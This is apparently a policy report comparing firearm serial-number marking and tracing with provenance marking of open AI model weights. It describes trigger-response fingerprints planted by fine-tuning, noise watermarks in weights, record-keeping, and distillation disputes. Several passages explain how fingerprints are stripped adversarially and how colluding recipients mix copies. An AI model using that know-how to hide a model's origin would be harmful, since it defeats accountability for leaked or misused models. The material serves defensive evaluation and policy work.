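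The person who quantises a model could sign the result. Liu and Tsai point out that this proves who made the file but not that it is a faithful copy, because someone who had planted a hidden fault could also sign it. They recommend that the person sign a list of everything that went into the quantised version, including the hash of the original weights, so that anyone can redo the work and compare.

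Such a list would be the closest thing weights have to an import mark. A tracer who found it could go straight to the last person who altered the model and see which model that person started from. But everyone in the chain has to take part. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that every transformation requires new measurements and a new signature, and that files can exceed a terabyte. Honest hobbyists might do this if their tools did it for them, but someone who has stripped out a model's safeguards to sell it to fraudsters will not.

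### Training a secret into the model

An embedded fingerprint doesn't depend on the file staying the same. In the most common kind, the owner picks a secret prompt, called a trigger, and a response that no ordinary model would give to it. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it reliably gives that response to the trigger, and includes ordinary examples in the training so that its other answers change as little as possible. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines a match as an output that begins with the planted response. The owner can do this through a website that runs the model, without access to the suspect's files.

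*DNF* (2026) planted a fingerprint in three models of seven or eight billion weights by training a small adapter of inner width 8 for thirty passes over the data. The planted response was the phrase "I AM A LIVE".

A gibberish trigger will never come up in normal use, but the operator of a stolen model can filter it out. A natural question gets past the filter, but an ordinary user may ask it by accident and receive a baffling reply. *Construction-Driven Injection* recommends triggers that look statistically like normal text but that users are unlikely to enter by chance.

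Researchers have tried several ways around this. *ForgetMark* (2026) removes answers from the model instead of adding them. The owner finds 100 prompts that the model answers very predictably and trains it to stop giving those answers. A suspect model with the same gaps probably has the same origin. *KinGuard* (2026) trains the model on private stories about family relationships and tests how well a suspect model continues them. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's identity over many harmless-looking questions, so that no single answer reveals it but all the answers together do.

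*From Bits to Beliefs* reports the strongest results of the group. The method detected its fingerprint in all three open-weight models tested, both before and after every modification the researchers tried. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by at most 0.02. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, that is up to two more wrong answers per hundred questions, and a developer competing on a leaderboard might well refuse to accept that loss. The researchers chose the modifications themselves, and a determined opponent would choose others.

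Detection rates can be compared across these papers only after checking what each one measures, because several use the term "fingerprint success rate" for different things. In *DNF*, it is the share of triggers that produce the planted response. In *ForgetMark*, it is the share of prompts whose usual answer has become very unlikely or has disappeared from the output. In *KinGuard*, it measures how well the test separates fingerprinted material from other material, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. A score of 100 per cent on the *DNF* measure doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model, so a government that buys or requires fingerprinting should ask for that number separately.

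### Writing a mark into the numbers

A developer can also mark the weights without teaching the model anything. Casper and colleagues describe methods that add a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which the owner detects by examining them. They distinguish these from marks that software adds while a model generates text, which anyone running an open-weight model can switch off.

A simplified version shows the principle. The owner draws a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and releases w + εs in place of each weight w, where s is the secret sign and ε is very small. When a suspect copy v appears, the owner subtracts the original weights and adds up how well the differences agree with the secret signs:

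T = (1 / σ√n) × Σ s(v − w)

Here n is the number of weights in the check and σ is the typical size of the other changes, such as those from fine-tuning or rounding. T will usually be between −2 and 2 for a copy without the mark, and will average ε√n/σ for a marked copy. If the mark is a hundredth as large as the other changes, a check of one million weights gives an average T of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, far above what chance would usually produce. A 27-billion-weight model has room for many such marks, and because each one is so faint, the effect on quality should be slight.

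This check requires the suspect copy's weights, so it would have helped the police with the server they seized but wouldn't help with a website that only answers questions. It also assumes the copy has kept the original layout.

### How the marks compare with the ITI's criteria

| The ITI asks for a mark that is | Stamped serial number | Signature | Embedded fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous without tools | Yes | No, but anyone can run the free software | No |
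| Readable by every state | Yes | Yes, with the publisher's public key | Only by someone who knows the secret |
| Durable | For decades, unless someone grinds it off | Until the first change to the file | Often through fine-tuning and rounding, according to its designers |
| Recoverable | Often, if deep enough | No | Partly, if some of the pairs survive |
| Unique to one item | Yes | Unique to one file, which all exact copies share | Unique to one model, or to one recipient if copies differ |

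Secrecy is the most awkward entry in the table. A rifle's serial number works because anyone can read it any number of times, whereas using a fingerprint pair can make it useless. When the owner sends a trigger to a suspect's website, the operator can record it, block it, or train the model to answer it normally. If the owner produces the pair in court, it becomes public. A government that wanted to check models routinely would have to hold thousands of companies' secrets, and if these leaked, offenders would know which triggers to train away.

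There are partial remedies. An owner can plant many pairs and use only a few in each check. A neutral laboratory could hold the secrets and run the tests for all parties. The owner could also publish a hash of the list on the day of release. The hash reveals nothing about the pairs, but it later proves that the owner chose them in advance rather than searching for prompts that happened to produce a match. Courts would probably require a safeguard like this, since the person who claims a model has a financial interest in the result.

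### How many matches are enough

Fine-tuning may break some of the prompt-answer pairs, so an owner can't require every pair to match. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) sets out a typical rule. The owner keeps a private set of prompts, each with a recorded answer that differs from the model's normal one. The owner then counts how often the suspect model gives exactly the recorded answer, and claims ownership if the share of matches reaches a threshold set in advance.

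Take ten pairs and suppose that an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of matching each one. If the owner requires three matches and the matches are independent, the probability of a false claim is

C(10,3) × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ + … ≈ 0.00011,

where C(10,3) = 120 is the number of ways to choose three pairs out of ten and the dots stand for the much smaller chances of four or more matches. That is about one in 8,800, which would be good evidence against a single suspect whom the police had other reasons to investigate.

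A three-match result would be poor evidence in a search. Hugging Face hosts around three million models, and an owner who ran the test on all of them would expect about 340 false positives. Requiring five matches brings the expected number below 0.1 but misses more real derivatives. If each pair has a one-half chance of surviving fine-tuning, a true derivative passes the three-match test about 95 per cent of the time and the five-match test about 62 per cent. An owner who plans to search widely should plant more pairs as well as raise the threshold.

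The calculation also depends heavily on its two assumptions. Matches may not be independent if all the triggers share one response, as they did in *DNF*, because whatever makes an unrelated model give the phrase once may make it do so every time. If it always did, the chance of a false claim would be 1 per cent, nearly ninety times higher. The 1 per cent figure is too high for a strange phrase and far too low for short answers. If each prompt had four possible answers and the unrelated model guessed at random, it would get three or more matches out of ten nearly half the time.

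### Giving each recipient a different copy

These marks can serve as serial numbers only if each recipient gets a slightly different version, as the forty hospitals did. If each mark is either present or absent, distinguishing 10,000 recipients takes at least 14 marks, because 13 give only 8,192 combinations and 14 give 16,384.

Fourteen marks are enough only if recipients never compare copies. Two who do will see exactly where their files differ, which will be at about seven of the marks, and can build a new file that takes some marks from each. If the developer assigned the codes at random, about 61 per cent of all possible codes belong to a recipient, so the mixed file will probably match a real recipient's code, usually an innocent one's.

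The remedy is to use many more marks than the minimum. Suppose each recipient gets a random pattern of 200 marks. An innocent recipient's pattern will match the mixed file in about 100 places. The two cheats' patterns match each other in about 100 places, which they can't detect and so leave alone. At least one of them must have supplied half or more of the remaining marks, so that person's pattern will match the file in at least about 150 places. If the developer accuses only people with 137 or more matches, the chance of accusing any of the 9,998 innocent recipients is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the cheats can only choose between the versions they hold and cannot erase a mark.

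Larger groups are harder to catch. Ten recipients who average their copies weaken each person's noise pattern to a tenth of its strength, and in the earlier calculation T falls from 10 to 1, which is indistinguishable from chance. To get back to 10, the developer must check 100 million weights, a hundred times as many. A large model has that many, but the developer has to plan for this before sending out the first copy.

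Each distinct copy also needs its own signature, because a signature covers one exact set of files. Storing 10,000 full copies of a 54-gigabyte model would take 540 terabytes, but a developer could instead keep one original and a short secret key for each recipient, and generate the copies on demand. Doing all of this for forty hospitals would cost little.

Numbering each copy would achieve little for open weights. A hosting platform could in principle give every account a copy with its own number, but once one user uploaded theirs elsewhere, everyone who downloaded it from there would have that user's number.

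## Marks that are removed and items that never had one

A serial number helps investigators only if it is still on the weapon when police find it. Some people grind the number off, and some guns never had one. Models can also lose a fingerprint or never receive one, but how hard it is to evade tracing differs greatly between guns and models.

### How often numbers disappear

Governments have little shared data on erased marks. In June 2024, UN member states recommended a study of the subject. In its *Call for Interviews* a year later, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) was still asking governments and gun manufacturers for basic information about their experience. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons recovered in war zones, did the research. It held an event on erased marks with UNODA and Switzerland during the June 2026 UN meeting on small arms. The technical expert group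 that met that week was still discussing whether states should tell each other how and why people erase marks.

National trace figures give only a rough idea of the problem. Canada's federal police completed traces of 4,197 crime guns in 2024 and identified a source for 2,814 of them, about two-thirds, according to CFJC Today. The police count any gun with an erased or altered serial number as a crime gun. The untraced third presumably includes many of these, along with guns whose marks were intact but whose records did not lead to a source.

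### What remains under a ground-down number

Stamping permanently deforms some of the metal beneath the mark, so the damage may remain after someone grinds the surface smooth. Forensic laboratories have several ways to make this damage visible.

Acid etching is the oldest common method of recovering a removed mark. The examiner polishes the area to a mirror finish and applies a solution chosen for the metal. The acid eats the metal disordered by stamping faster than the metal around it, so the characters slowly reappear. Arancibia and colleagues needed between a few minutes and two hours per sample. Etching works on most metals but destroys some of the surface, and polishing too far can remove the trace.

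Magnetic methods leave the surface intact, so examiners can try them first and still etch the same part afterwards. In the common version, the examiner magnetises the part and sprays it with oil containing iron particles, which collect where the metal is disordered. This works only on magnetic metals, so it does not work on an aluminium frame. It can also miss marks that acid would find. Arancibia and colleagues tried both methods on two mild steel plates with laser marks 0.14 mm deep, and only the acid recovered the marks.

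A magneto-optical sensor uses light instead of iron particles. The examiner places the sensor on the metal, and small differences in the magnetic field change the polarisation of the light the sensor reflects. Software turns these changes into an image. The Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *Validation and Evaluation of Magneto-Optical Imaging Technology for Recovering Obliterated Serial Numbers* reports that the sensor revealed erased numbers on test bars in real time without damaging them. The sensor has to touch the metal and works only on certain metals, including steel.

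Electron diffraction maps the damage to the metal's crystals directly. In 2015, researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, hammered the letter X into stainless steel to a depth of up to 0.14 mm, polished it away and scanned the surface with an electron microscope. Damaged crystal scatters electrons in a more blurred pattern than undamaged crystal, so a map of the blurring showed the X. They found damage about 0.76 mm down, more than five times the depth of the stamp, which is close to the sixfold figure in the UN's guidance. An eight-character number would have taken a technician three full days, though the researchers thought it could be done in an hour. They hadn't yet shown that the technique could recover numbers that acid couldn't.

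Even with these methods, examiners fail with most erased stamps, partly because grinding can go deeper than the damage.

### Combining two kinds of mark

Experts disagree about how well laser marks can be recovered after they are removed. IANSA and IPIS's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026), a briefing by a network of anti-gun-violence groups and a Belgian research institute, describes laser marks as easier to erase and harder to recover. Arancibia and colleagues got better results, but their laboratory test removed the marks less aggressively than a criminal would.

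In June 2026 the UN expert group discussed a compromise. Manufacturers would use a mechanical method such as stamping for the serial number on the core component, and could use lasers for the other marks. The number a tracer most needs would then have the best chance of surviving, and lasers would remain available for work they do well, such as adding import marks to an assembled gun. The states didn't adopt the proposal. They also reported inconsistent practice on how deep a mark must be for a laboratory to recover it, and would need to settle that first.

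The proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of plastic frames. Nicolin, Domit and colleagues (2026) report in *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, a UNIDIR primer, that most manufacturers, perhaps all, have stopped marking the plastic itself. Some embed a metal tag in the frame. Ripping out the tag should wreck the frame, but people have removed it from several models without critically damaging the gun. Other manufacturers cut a window in the plastic to show a number on the metal underneath. That number is easier to restore, but it identifies an internal part, which adds to the confusion over numbers on modular guns.

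### Fingerprints after ordinary changes

Most people who alter a model's weights do so for reasons unrelated to its fingerprint, such as making the model fit on a laptop or improving its Korean. A fingerprint has to survive these changes before its resistance to deliberate removal matters.

One can calculate how well the faint noise pattern described earlier survives fine-tuning. In a simple example, a typical weight has size 1, the secret mark on each weight is 0.001, and the check covers one million weights. If fine-tuning shifts each weight by about 0.1, the score T averages 10, as before, far above what chance would produce.

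| Change to the marked model | Average T |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 |
| Fine-tuning, then quantisation to four bits | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then pruning half the weights | 7.1 |
| Merging two fine-tuned models that both carry the mark | 14 |
| Merging two fine-tuned models, only one of which carries it | 7.1 |

Quantisation does not remove even a mark this small. With a rounding step of 0.4, a shift of 0.001 changes the stored value of only about one weight in 400, but each of those weights moves by a whole step, so the average shift across all the weights stays the same. Rounding also adds noise of about 0.4/√12 ≈ 0.115 per weight, which lowers the score.

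Pruning means setting some weights to zero so that the model needs less memory or arithmetic. If half the weights are pruned, the owner checks only the remaining half, which divides T by √2.

Merging two models is a much smaller threat to tracing ancestry than to tracing leaks. If the developer marked the base model, both parents carry the same mark. Averaging them preserves the mark in full and partly cancels their separate fine-tuning changes, so T rises. If the mark identifies one recipient's copy, averaging halves it.

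Real methods may do worse than this arithmetic implies. In *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), Cong, Ran and colleagues found that the fingerprints they tested survived merging but the watermarks they tested didn't.

The same calculation doesn't suit prompt-and-answer fingerprints, because each pair either works or fails. The main defence is to plant many pairs. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 in a model with eight billion weights without noticeably harming it, and reported that the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. If a later user's fine-tuning broke 95 per cent of them, about 1,230 would still work. An unrelated model with a 1 per cent chance of matching each pair would match about 246, give or take 16, so the owner could easily tell the two apart.

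### Fingerprints under attack

The results are much worse when somebody tries to defeat the fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest company hosting a stolen model and trying to hide its origin. They attacked ten recently proposed schemes and defeated the ownership check for all ten, while the model stayed useful to its customers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* attributes this to earlier researchers' tests, which mostly covered fine-tuning, merging and changes of prompt by users who meant no harm.

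The attacks also take little computation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *MEraser* that they had completely removed prompt-and-answer fingerprints from several models with fewer than 1,000 training examples. That is less training than the 10,000-example fine-tuning run in the calculation about the EU's threshold.

These evaluations do not show that every possible fingerprint will fail, and they predate the 2026 designs described earlier. But most of the favourable results come from the schemes' own designers. A buyer should treat "survives fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging" as a claim about careless users. The most informative published result for determined users is that none of ten schemes held up.

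An employee at one of the forty hospitals who sells a copy of the weights to a gang may not know that it carries a mark, and may not have the skill to remove it. Small-arms traffickers don't always grind off serial numbers either. A fingerprint that any specialist can remove will still identify some leakers, but the developer shouldn't promise that it will identify all of them.

### Restoring an erased fingerprint

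The closest equivalent to acid etching is to check more weights. Suppose someone's changes have reduced T to 0.5 in a check of one million weights, which looks like chance. If the owner put the mark on all 27 billion weights, checking the whole file multiplies T by √27,000, or about 164, raising it to about 82. Like etching a ground-down stamp, this more sensitive test can detect a remaining trace, but it won't help if an attacker has cancelled the pattern completely.

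The owner of a model marked with prompt-and-answer pairs can try pairs that were never used before. But if the attacker's training has broken the whole set, no available laboratory method can recover the answers the way etching can recover a filed-off serial number.

A model's developer has one advantage over a firearms examiner, who has no undamaged copy of a recovered pistol. The developer still has the base model and can compare a suspect file with it weight by weight. Intrinsic fingerprints may also show where the model came from after the planted mark is gone.

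Erasure is harder to detect in a model than on a gun. A police officer who sees a polished patch where a serial number should be knows that somebody tampered with the gun, even if the laboratory recovers nothing. Legislators can make the tampering an offence, an option the expert group discussed. A model whose fingerprint has been removed looks like any other fine-tuned model, so an investigator has no reason to suspect that a mark is missing unless they already know that the base model carried one.

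### Guns that never had a number

Other guns never had a mark because their makers had no duty to add one. Police and journalists often call them ghost guns, and American officials call them privately made firearms. Nicolin and colleagues place them within the wider category of craft production, which ranges from crude workshop guns to weapons that combine industrial and home-made parts.

One of the two main ways people obtain unmarked guns is to buy parts that the law doesn't treat as a firearm, such as a nearly finished receiver, and complete the weapon at home. Modular designs make this easier, because several companies sell compatible parts and may follow different national rules on which parts need a serial number. Nicolin and colleagues show one such pistol, which police recovered at a homicide scene. Its maker had combined unmarked commercial parts with a home-made control unit.

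Others print some or most of the parts. The best-known early design, the Liberator of 2013, fired a single shot. By 2024, designers had released a semi-automatic carbine that needs no regulated parts, with detailed instructions that take much less skill to follow than earlier ones. Criminals have used printed guns, and fighters have occasionally used them in conflicts.

The number of unmarked guns in the United States has grown quickly. American police submitted about 1,600 suspected privately made firearms for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and about 27,500 in 2023, by ATF's count. Weingarten (2025), writing for a gun-rights group, uses ATF's data to compare them with all the guns traced. The 92,702 submitted from 2017 to 2023 were 3.2 per cent of the total, and the share in 2023 was 5.4 per cent. Suspected privately made firearms were connected with 1.5 per cent of the gun homicides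 in the data.

Those figures probably understate the problem, because police have less reason to submit a gun for tracing when it has no serial number. The reported increase may also overstate the real growth, since officers learned to recognise and report these guns over the same period. Canada's figure is lower. Of the 4,197 crime guns traced there in 2024, 67 (1.6 per cent) were privately made. Even if all 67 were among the guns with no known source, they would account for fewer than one in twenty of those failed traces.

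This is why some states in the expert group warned against moving resources away from work on ordinary diversion. Others want controls on printing, including software that stops a printer from producing gun parts. Both positions make sense for now, because factory guns with lost records cause far more failed traces today than home-made guns do, but the number of home-made guns rises each time a better design appears online.

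### American law after VanDerStok

American federal law has long required licensed manufacturers to mark their guns, but until recently it was unclear whether this duty covered kits of parts. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and the frame or receiver of such a weapon. In 2022, ATF issued a rule that applied both parts of the definition to some kits and unfinished frames. Companies selling them would need a licence and have to add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks on buyers.

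Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that a kit isn't a weapon and an unfinished frame isn't a frame. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. In the majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch described how a person who had never seen one such kit before used common tools to turn it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. He reasoned that a kit like that falls within the ordinary meaning of a weapon that is readily convertible.

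The decision was narrow. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the government only had to show that it was valid for some products. The Court left open whether the rule covers kits that take much more work to finish, and manufacturers can still dispute that case by case. Because ATF wrote the rule, a later administration can rewrite it without an act of Congress.

The rule applies to businesses. Federal law still lets a person who may lawfully own guns make one for personal use without a serial number, although several states, including California, forbid it. The rule therefore works well for kits, which pass through a seller, but poorly for guns printed at home, because there is no seller to regulate.

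### Developers outside the scheme

A developer that doesn't mark its models is more like a gun factory in a country without a marking law than a hobbyist with a 3D printer. Few developers train large models from scratch, because it is expensive. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A printer that can make gun parts costs a few hundred dollars.

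Such developers also tend to publish under their own names, because reputation is much of what they gain from giving a model away. The lack of a fingerprint does no harm until someone else alters the model and hides its origin.

But a few developers can account for a large part of the market. Chinese companies made the base models for about half of the South Korean releases counted earlier. A marking scheme that only American developers joined would miss those releases from the start.

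Outsiders can make up for some missing marks without the developer's cooperation. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of release, record the hash of every file and keep a reference copy for later comparison. Outsiders can't do the same for a gun made in a garage, because they don't know it exists until the police find it. They also can't do it for restricted weights, because they can't download them.

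### Models made by distillation

Distillation copies no weights, so a mark in the weights does not carry over to the new model. A mark made of secret prompt-and-answer pairs usually does not carry over either, because the new model learns only from the questions its developer asks, and the developer is unlikely to include the secret ones by chance.

American laboratories accused Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale in February 2026. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek was continuing to train on American models' outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused and were asking Washington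 for help against them.

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages, which might include text from other AI systems. Critics in America, including Elon Musk, responded to Anthropic by accusing it of hypocrisy, since it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

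The hypocrisy charge doesn't bear on whether the distillation took place. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, about 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Those answers can't have supplied the model's general knowledge, but they could still have helped in the later stages of training, where developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would make about 26 billion tokens, which is a very large amount for those later stages.

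Anthropic says it identified the companies mainly from network addresses, details of the requests and other account information. It didn't need to examine the resulting models. A distillation case therefore depends on the seller's customer records, much as a case about a legally sold rifle does. A company that resells access through thousands of accounts can make those records misleading.

A mark in a model's answers may add evidence that another model was trained on them. Some providers can bias their model's choice of words in a secret pattern that a statistical test detects. Someone who buys answers through a website can't switch this off. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on such text picks up the pattern. Even when only 5 per cent of the training text was marked, their test gave a result that would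 occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The provider has to mark its answers before anyone collects them, and the person distilling may rewrite the text before training on it.

### What evasion costs

| Way of avoiding a trace | Cost to the person who does it | What a tracer may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Grinding off a serial number | Minutes, for each gun | Deformed metal, which restores about a third of stamped numbers |
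| Building or printing an unmarked gun | A kit and perhaps half an hour, or a printer and more time | Marks on other parts; the seller's records, if there was a seller |
| Removing an embedded fingerprint | One short training job, for all later copies | The original to compare against; pairs the owner never used |
| Distilling a model | Access to the answers, plus a training run | Account records; a text watermark, if the provider used one |
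| Training an unmarked model | Millions of dollars | The publisher's name and an unaltered copy, if the weights are open |

The cost in the distillation entry depends on the scale. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good commercial model, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens would cost about $480,000. A laboratory can easily afford that, but a fraud gang has no reason to spend it because it can download an open-weight model for free.

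A gun that never had a serial number is harder to trace than one whose number was erased. An erased number can sometimes be recovered, and the manufacturer's record of it still exists. A 3D-printed gun has no such record, so a better laboratory wouldn't help. Erasure also has to be repeated for each gun.

For model weights, removed marks are a worse problem than models that were never marked. One competent person can strip the fingerprint from a model and upload the result, and everyone who downloads it afterwards gets an unmarked copy. If the hospital employee's buyer did this, the developer's forty distinct marks would be gone from every copy in circulation within a day. Developers who don't participate leave a serious gap in a scheme that traces ancestry, but they are few, they usually want credit for their models, and others can keep reference copies of what they publish. Money spent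 on a weights scheme should therefore go first to outside tests of whether fingerprints survive deliberate removal, before any government requires developers to use them.

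## Keeping records that outlast the item

A serial number, whether intact or restored in a laboratory, is useless to police without a record linking it to a holder. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* bases that conclusion on 3,087 requests the group sent to governments, manufacturers and dealers from 2015 to 2019. About 40 per cent of the requests got a response.

Investigators can also use records to detect false marks. About 2 per cent of the weapons the group traces are counterfeit, and the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan. In one case, investigators had two pistols marked as made by the Turkish manufacturer Girsan, and the company confirmed that it had made only one of them. Without that answer, they might have spent months trying to trace the counterfeit through Girsan's sales.

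### Thirty years, twenty years or ten

Under the ITI, each state chooses how to keep records but must have accurate ones for every marked weapon on its territory. Under paragraph 12, states should keep these records indefinitely "to the extent possible". They must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all others, including import and export records, for at least 20. The two treaties, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Firearms Protocol, set a minimum of ten years, so the longer periods are only politically binding.

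In 30 per cent of the traces that Conflict Armament Research attempted, the records were unavailable because they had been destroyed or discarded, the holder said they had "expired", or the company or state that held them no longer existed. Under paragraph 13 of the ITI, a company that goes out of business must pass its records to the state. The paragraph has no equivalent rule for states that dissolve, such as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, both of which made large numbers of rifles.

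The group established a date of manufacture for 2,578 recovered weapons. Of these, 71 per cent were more than 20 years old and 64 per cent were more than 30. Extending the minimum period for keeping records from 20 years to 30 would therefore help with only about 180 of them, and some 1,650 would still be too old to be covered.

These figures probably overstate the gap. The group works in war zones, where old rifles are common, and it measured age from manufacture. A rifle made in 1980 may have been sold in 2015, and the record of that sale would still be within the minimum retention period. But these periods are starting to expire. A state that recorded an export in December 2005, when the General Assembly adopted the ITI, has been free to destroy that record since December 2025.

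The group recommends keeping digital records indefinitely, which seems right. At a thousand characters per gun, records for all of the world's billion firearms would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The main expense is copying old paper files and maintaining systems that can read the records.

### Tracing without a central register

The United States traces guns without a general registry of who owns them. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars federal rules that would require dealers to move their records to a government facility or that would set up a registry of firearms, owners or sales. The exceptions are machine guns and a few other types, which the government has registered since 1934.

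For an ordinary pistol, dealers hold the records. ATF asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun, asks the wholesaler which shop bought it, and asks the shop to find the form the buyer filled in. A dealer who closes down sends the forms to ATF, which keeps them as images that staff can't search by buyer's name. Dealers could once destroy forms after 20 years, but ATF's 2022 rule on gun kits also ended that option.

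The main argument for this system is that an official who has a gun can find its first buyer, but nobody can use it to list the gun owners in a town. Many American gun owners fear that a government with such a list would use it to confiscate their guns. Dispersed records also limit the damage from a theft, since a burglar who robs one shop gets only that shop's records. ATF still handles hundreds of thousands of traces a year.

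Traces in the United States are slower and often stop earlier than in a country with a central register, which can often go straight to the last registered owner. Each American trace depends on how well several businesses keep their records. Federal law requires no record when one private owner sells to another in the same state, so the trail usually ends at the first retail sale. Both arrangements are compatible with the ITI, and the American one has won acceptance from people who would have opposed a register.

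### What a model's page records

For model weights, the nearest thing to a dealer's file is the model's page on Hugging Face. The uploader can name the parent model in the "base_model" field, and the platform uses these entries to draw a family tree. The page may also contain a model card, which describes what the model is for and how its developer trained it.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the tags to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were its direct children, and only two of those had children of their own. Tracing lineage this way is much faster than searching gun dealers' books, but it depends entirely on what uploaders state. The field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*.

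Fewer than 30 per cent of models on the platform specify a parent, according to Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Model cards often lack this information too. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60 per cent had no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. Many of the remaining cards named the root of the family instead of the immediate parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that the cards of about 165,000 models, one in five, named the immediate parent.

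Documentation may have improved since, but the figures are hard to compare. Horwitz and colleagues put the share of models without a card at over 50 per cent in one place and over 60 per cent in another, while Laufer and colleagues found 33 per cent a few months later. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards tend to get shorter and contain more template text from parent model to child model, so the records have less detail on derived models, where a tracer would need it.

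A blank field may also mean that the developer trained the model from scratch. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relied on human annotators to settle this question. They were instructed to look for a parent in the model card, the repository and the paper, and to record "No" if the developer had started from scratch. A platform could require uploaders to answer the same question, which would take them a few seconds.

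### How often the stated parent is wrong

Nobody seems to have measured how often uploaders name the wrong parent. The available studies mostly compare one statement by the uploader with another.

Some training software writes the name of the parent model, the one training started from, into the configuration file even if the uploader doesn't mention it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) collected parents' names from these files and from the descriptions on models' pages. Where a model had both sources, the researchers saw no discrepancies. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program that listed the model names in a card's text found the correct parent for 54.3 per cent of 2,055 derivatives. A more elaborate method, trained on the network of links between models, ranked the correct parent first in only 44.2 per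 cent of cases.

These results are encouraging about careless errors, since uploaders who name a parent seem to name it consistently. They are weak evidence about dishonesty, because someone who wants to hide a model's origin can change both the card and the configuration file. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project whose makers had substantially copied another model, and Huawei's denial in 2025 that it had derived its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen. A lineage test can check a declaration against the weights, but someone has to run it, and in the Huawei dispute no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

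Guessing a model's parent from its configuration is also risky. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a model whose size and vocabulary pointed to the general version of Qwen2.5, although its documented parent was the mathematics version.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is meant to be more complete than a model card. It lists a model's components, such as its training data, licence and source code, in a standard format that software can read. The two main formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can represent the whole chain from dataset to application. But *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that nothing fills them in automatically, and that only 7.1 per cent of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets.

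Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a free tool that also scores them out of 100. The average score was 54.3, but 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as the format's name and version number, which every bill had. The model-card category, worth up to 30 points, averaged under 6. Nearly every bill contained a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22 per cent) had anything beyond placeholder text.

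Some of the blanks may be caused by the tool. None of the 97,940 bills stated the model's intended use, although many model cards do, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. A more basic problem for tracing is that the fields they report don't include the base model, so a model could get full marks even if its base model isn't recorded.

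### What governments require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The accompanying code of practice includes a standard form on which providers state whether the model is a modification of an earlier one and, if so, which. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release, the same minimum as in the Arms Trade Treaty. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The Act also exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. Most people who fine-tune open-source models fall below the one-third compute threshold, so the Act produces few records of the derivatives that are hardest to trace.

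China has something closer to a central register. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, which publishes lists of approved services. Companies that build a product on a model that has already been filed go through a simpler registration and must tell users the model's name and filing number. The system is a useful record of which models consumer products are built on, and its lists include hundreds of services. But it covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so someone who only publishes weights or runs a model privately may never appear.

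### The Composer dispute

In March 2026, the American programming-tool company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. It soon admitted that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (2026) credits the discovery to a developer called Fynn, who found an internal identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5" in the service's responses within hours of the release, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees.

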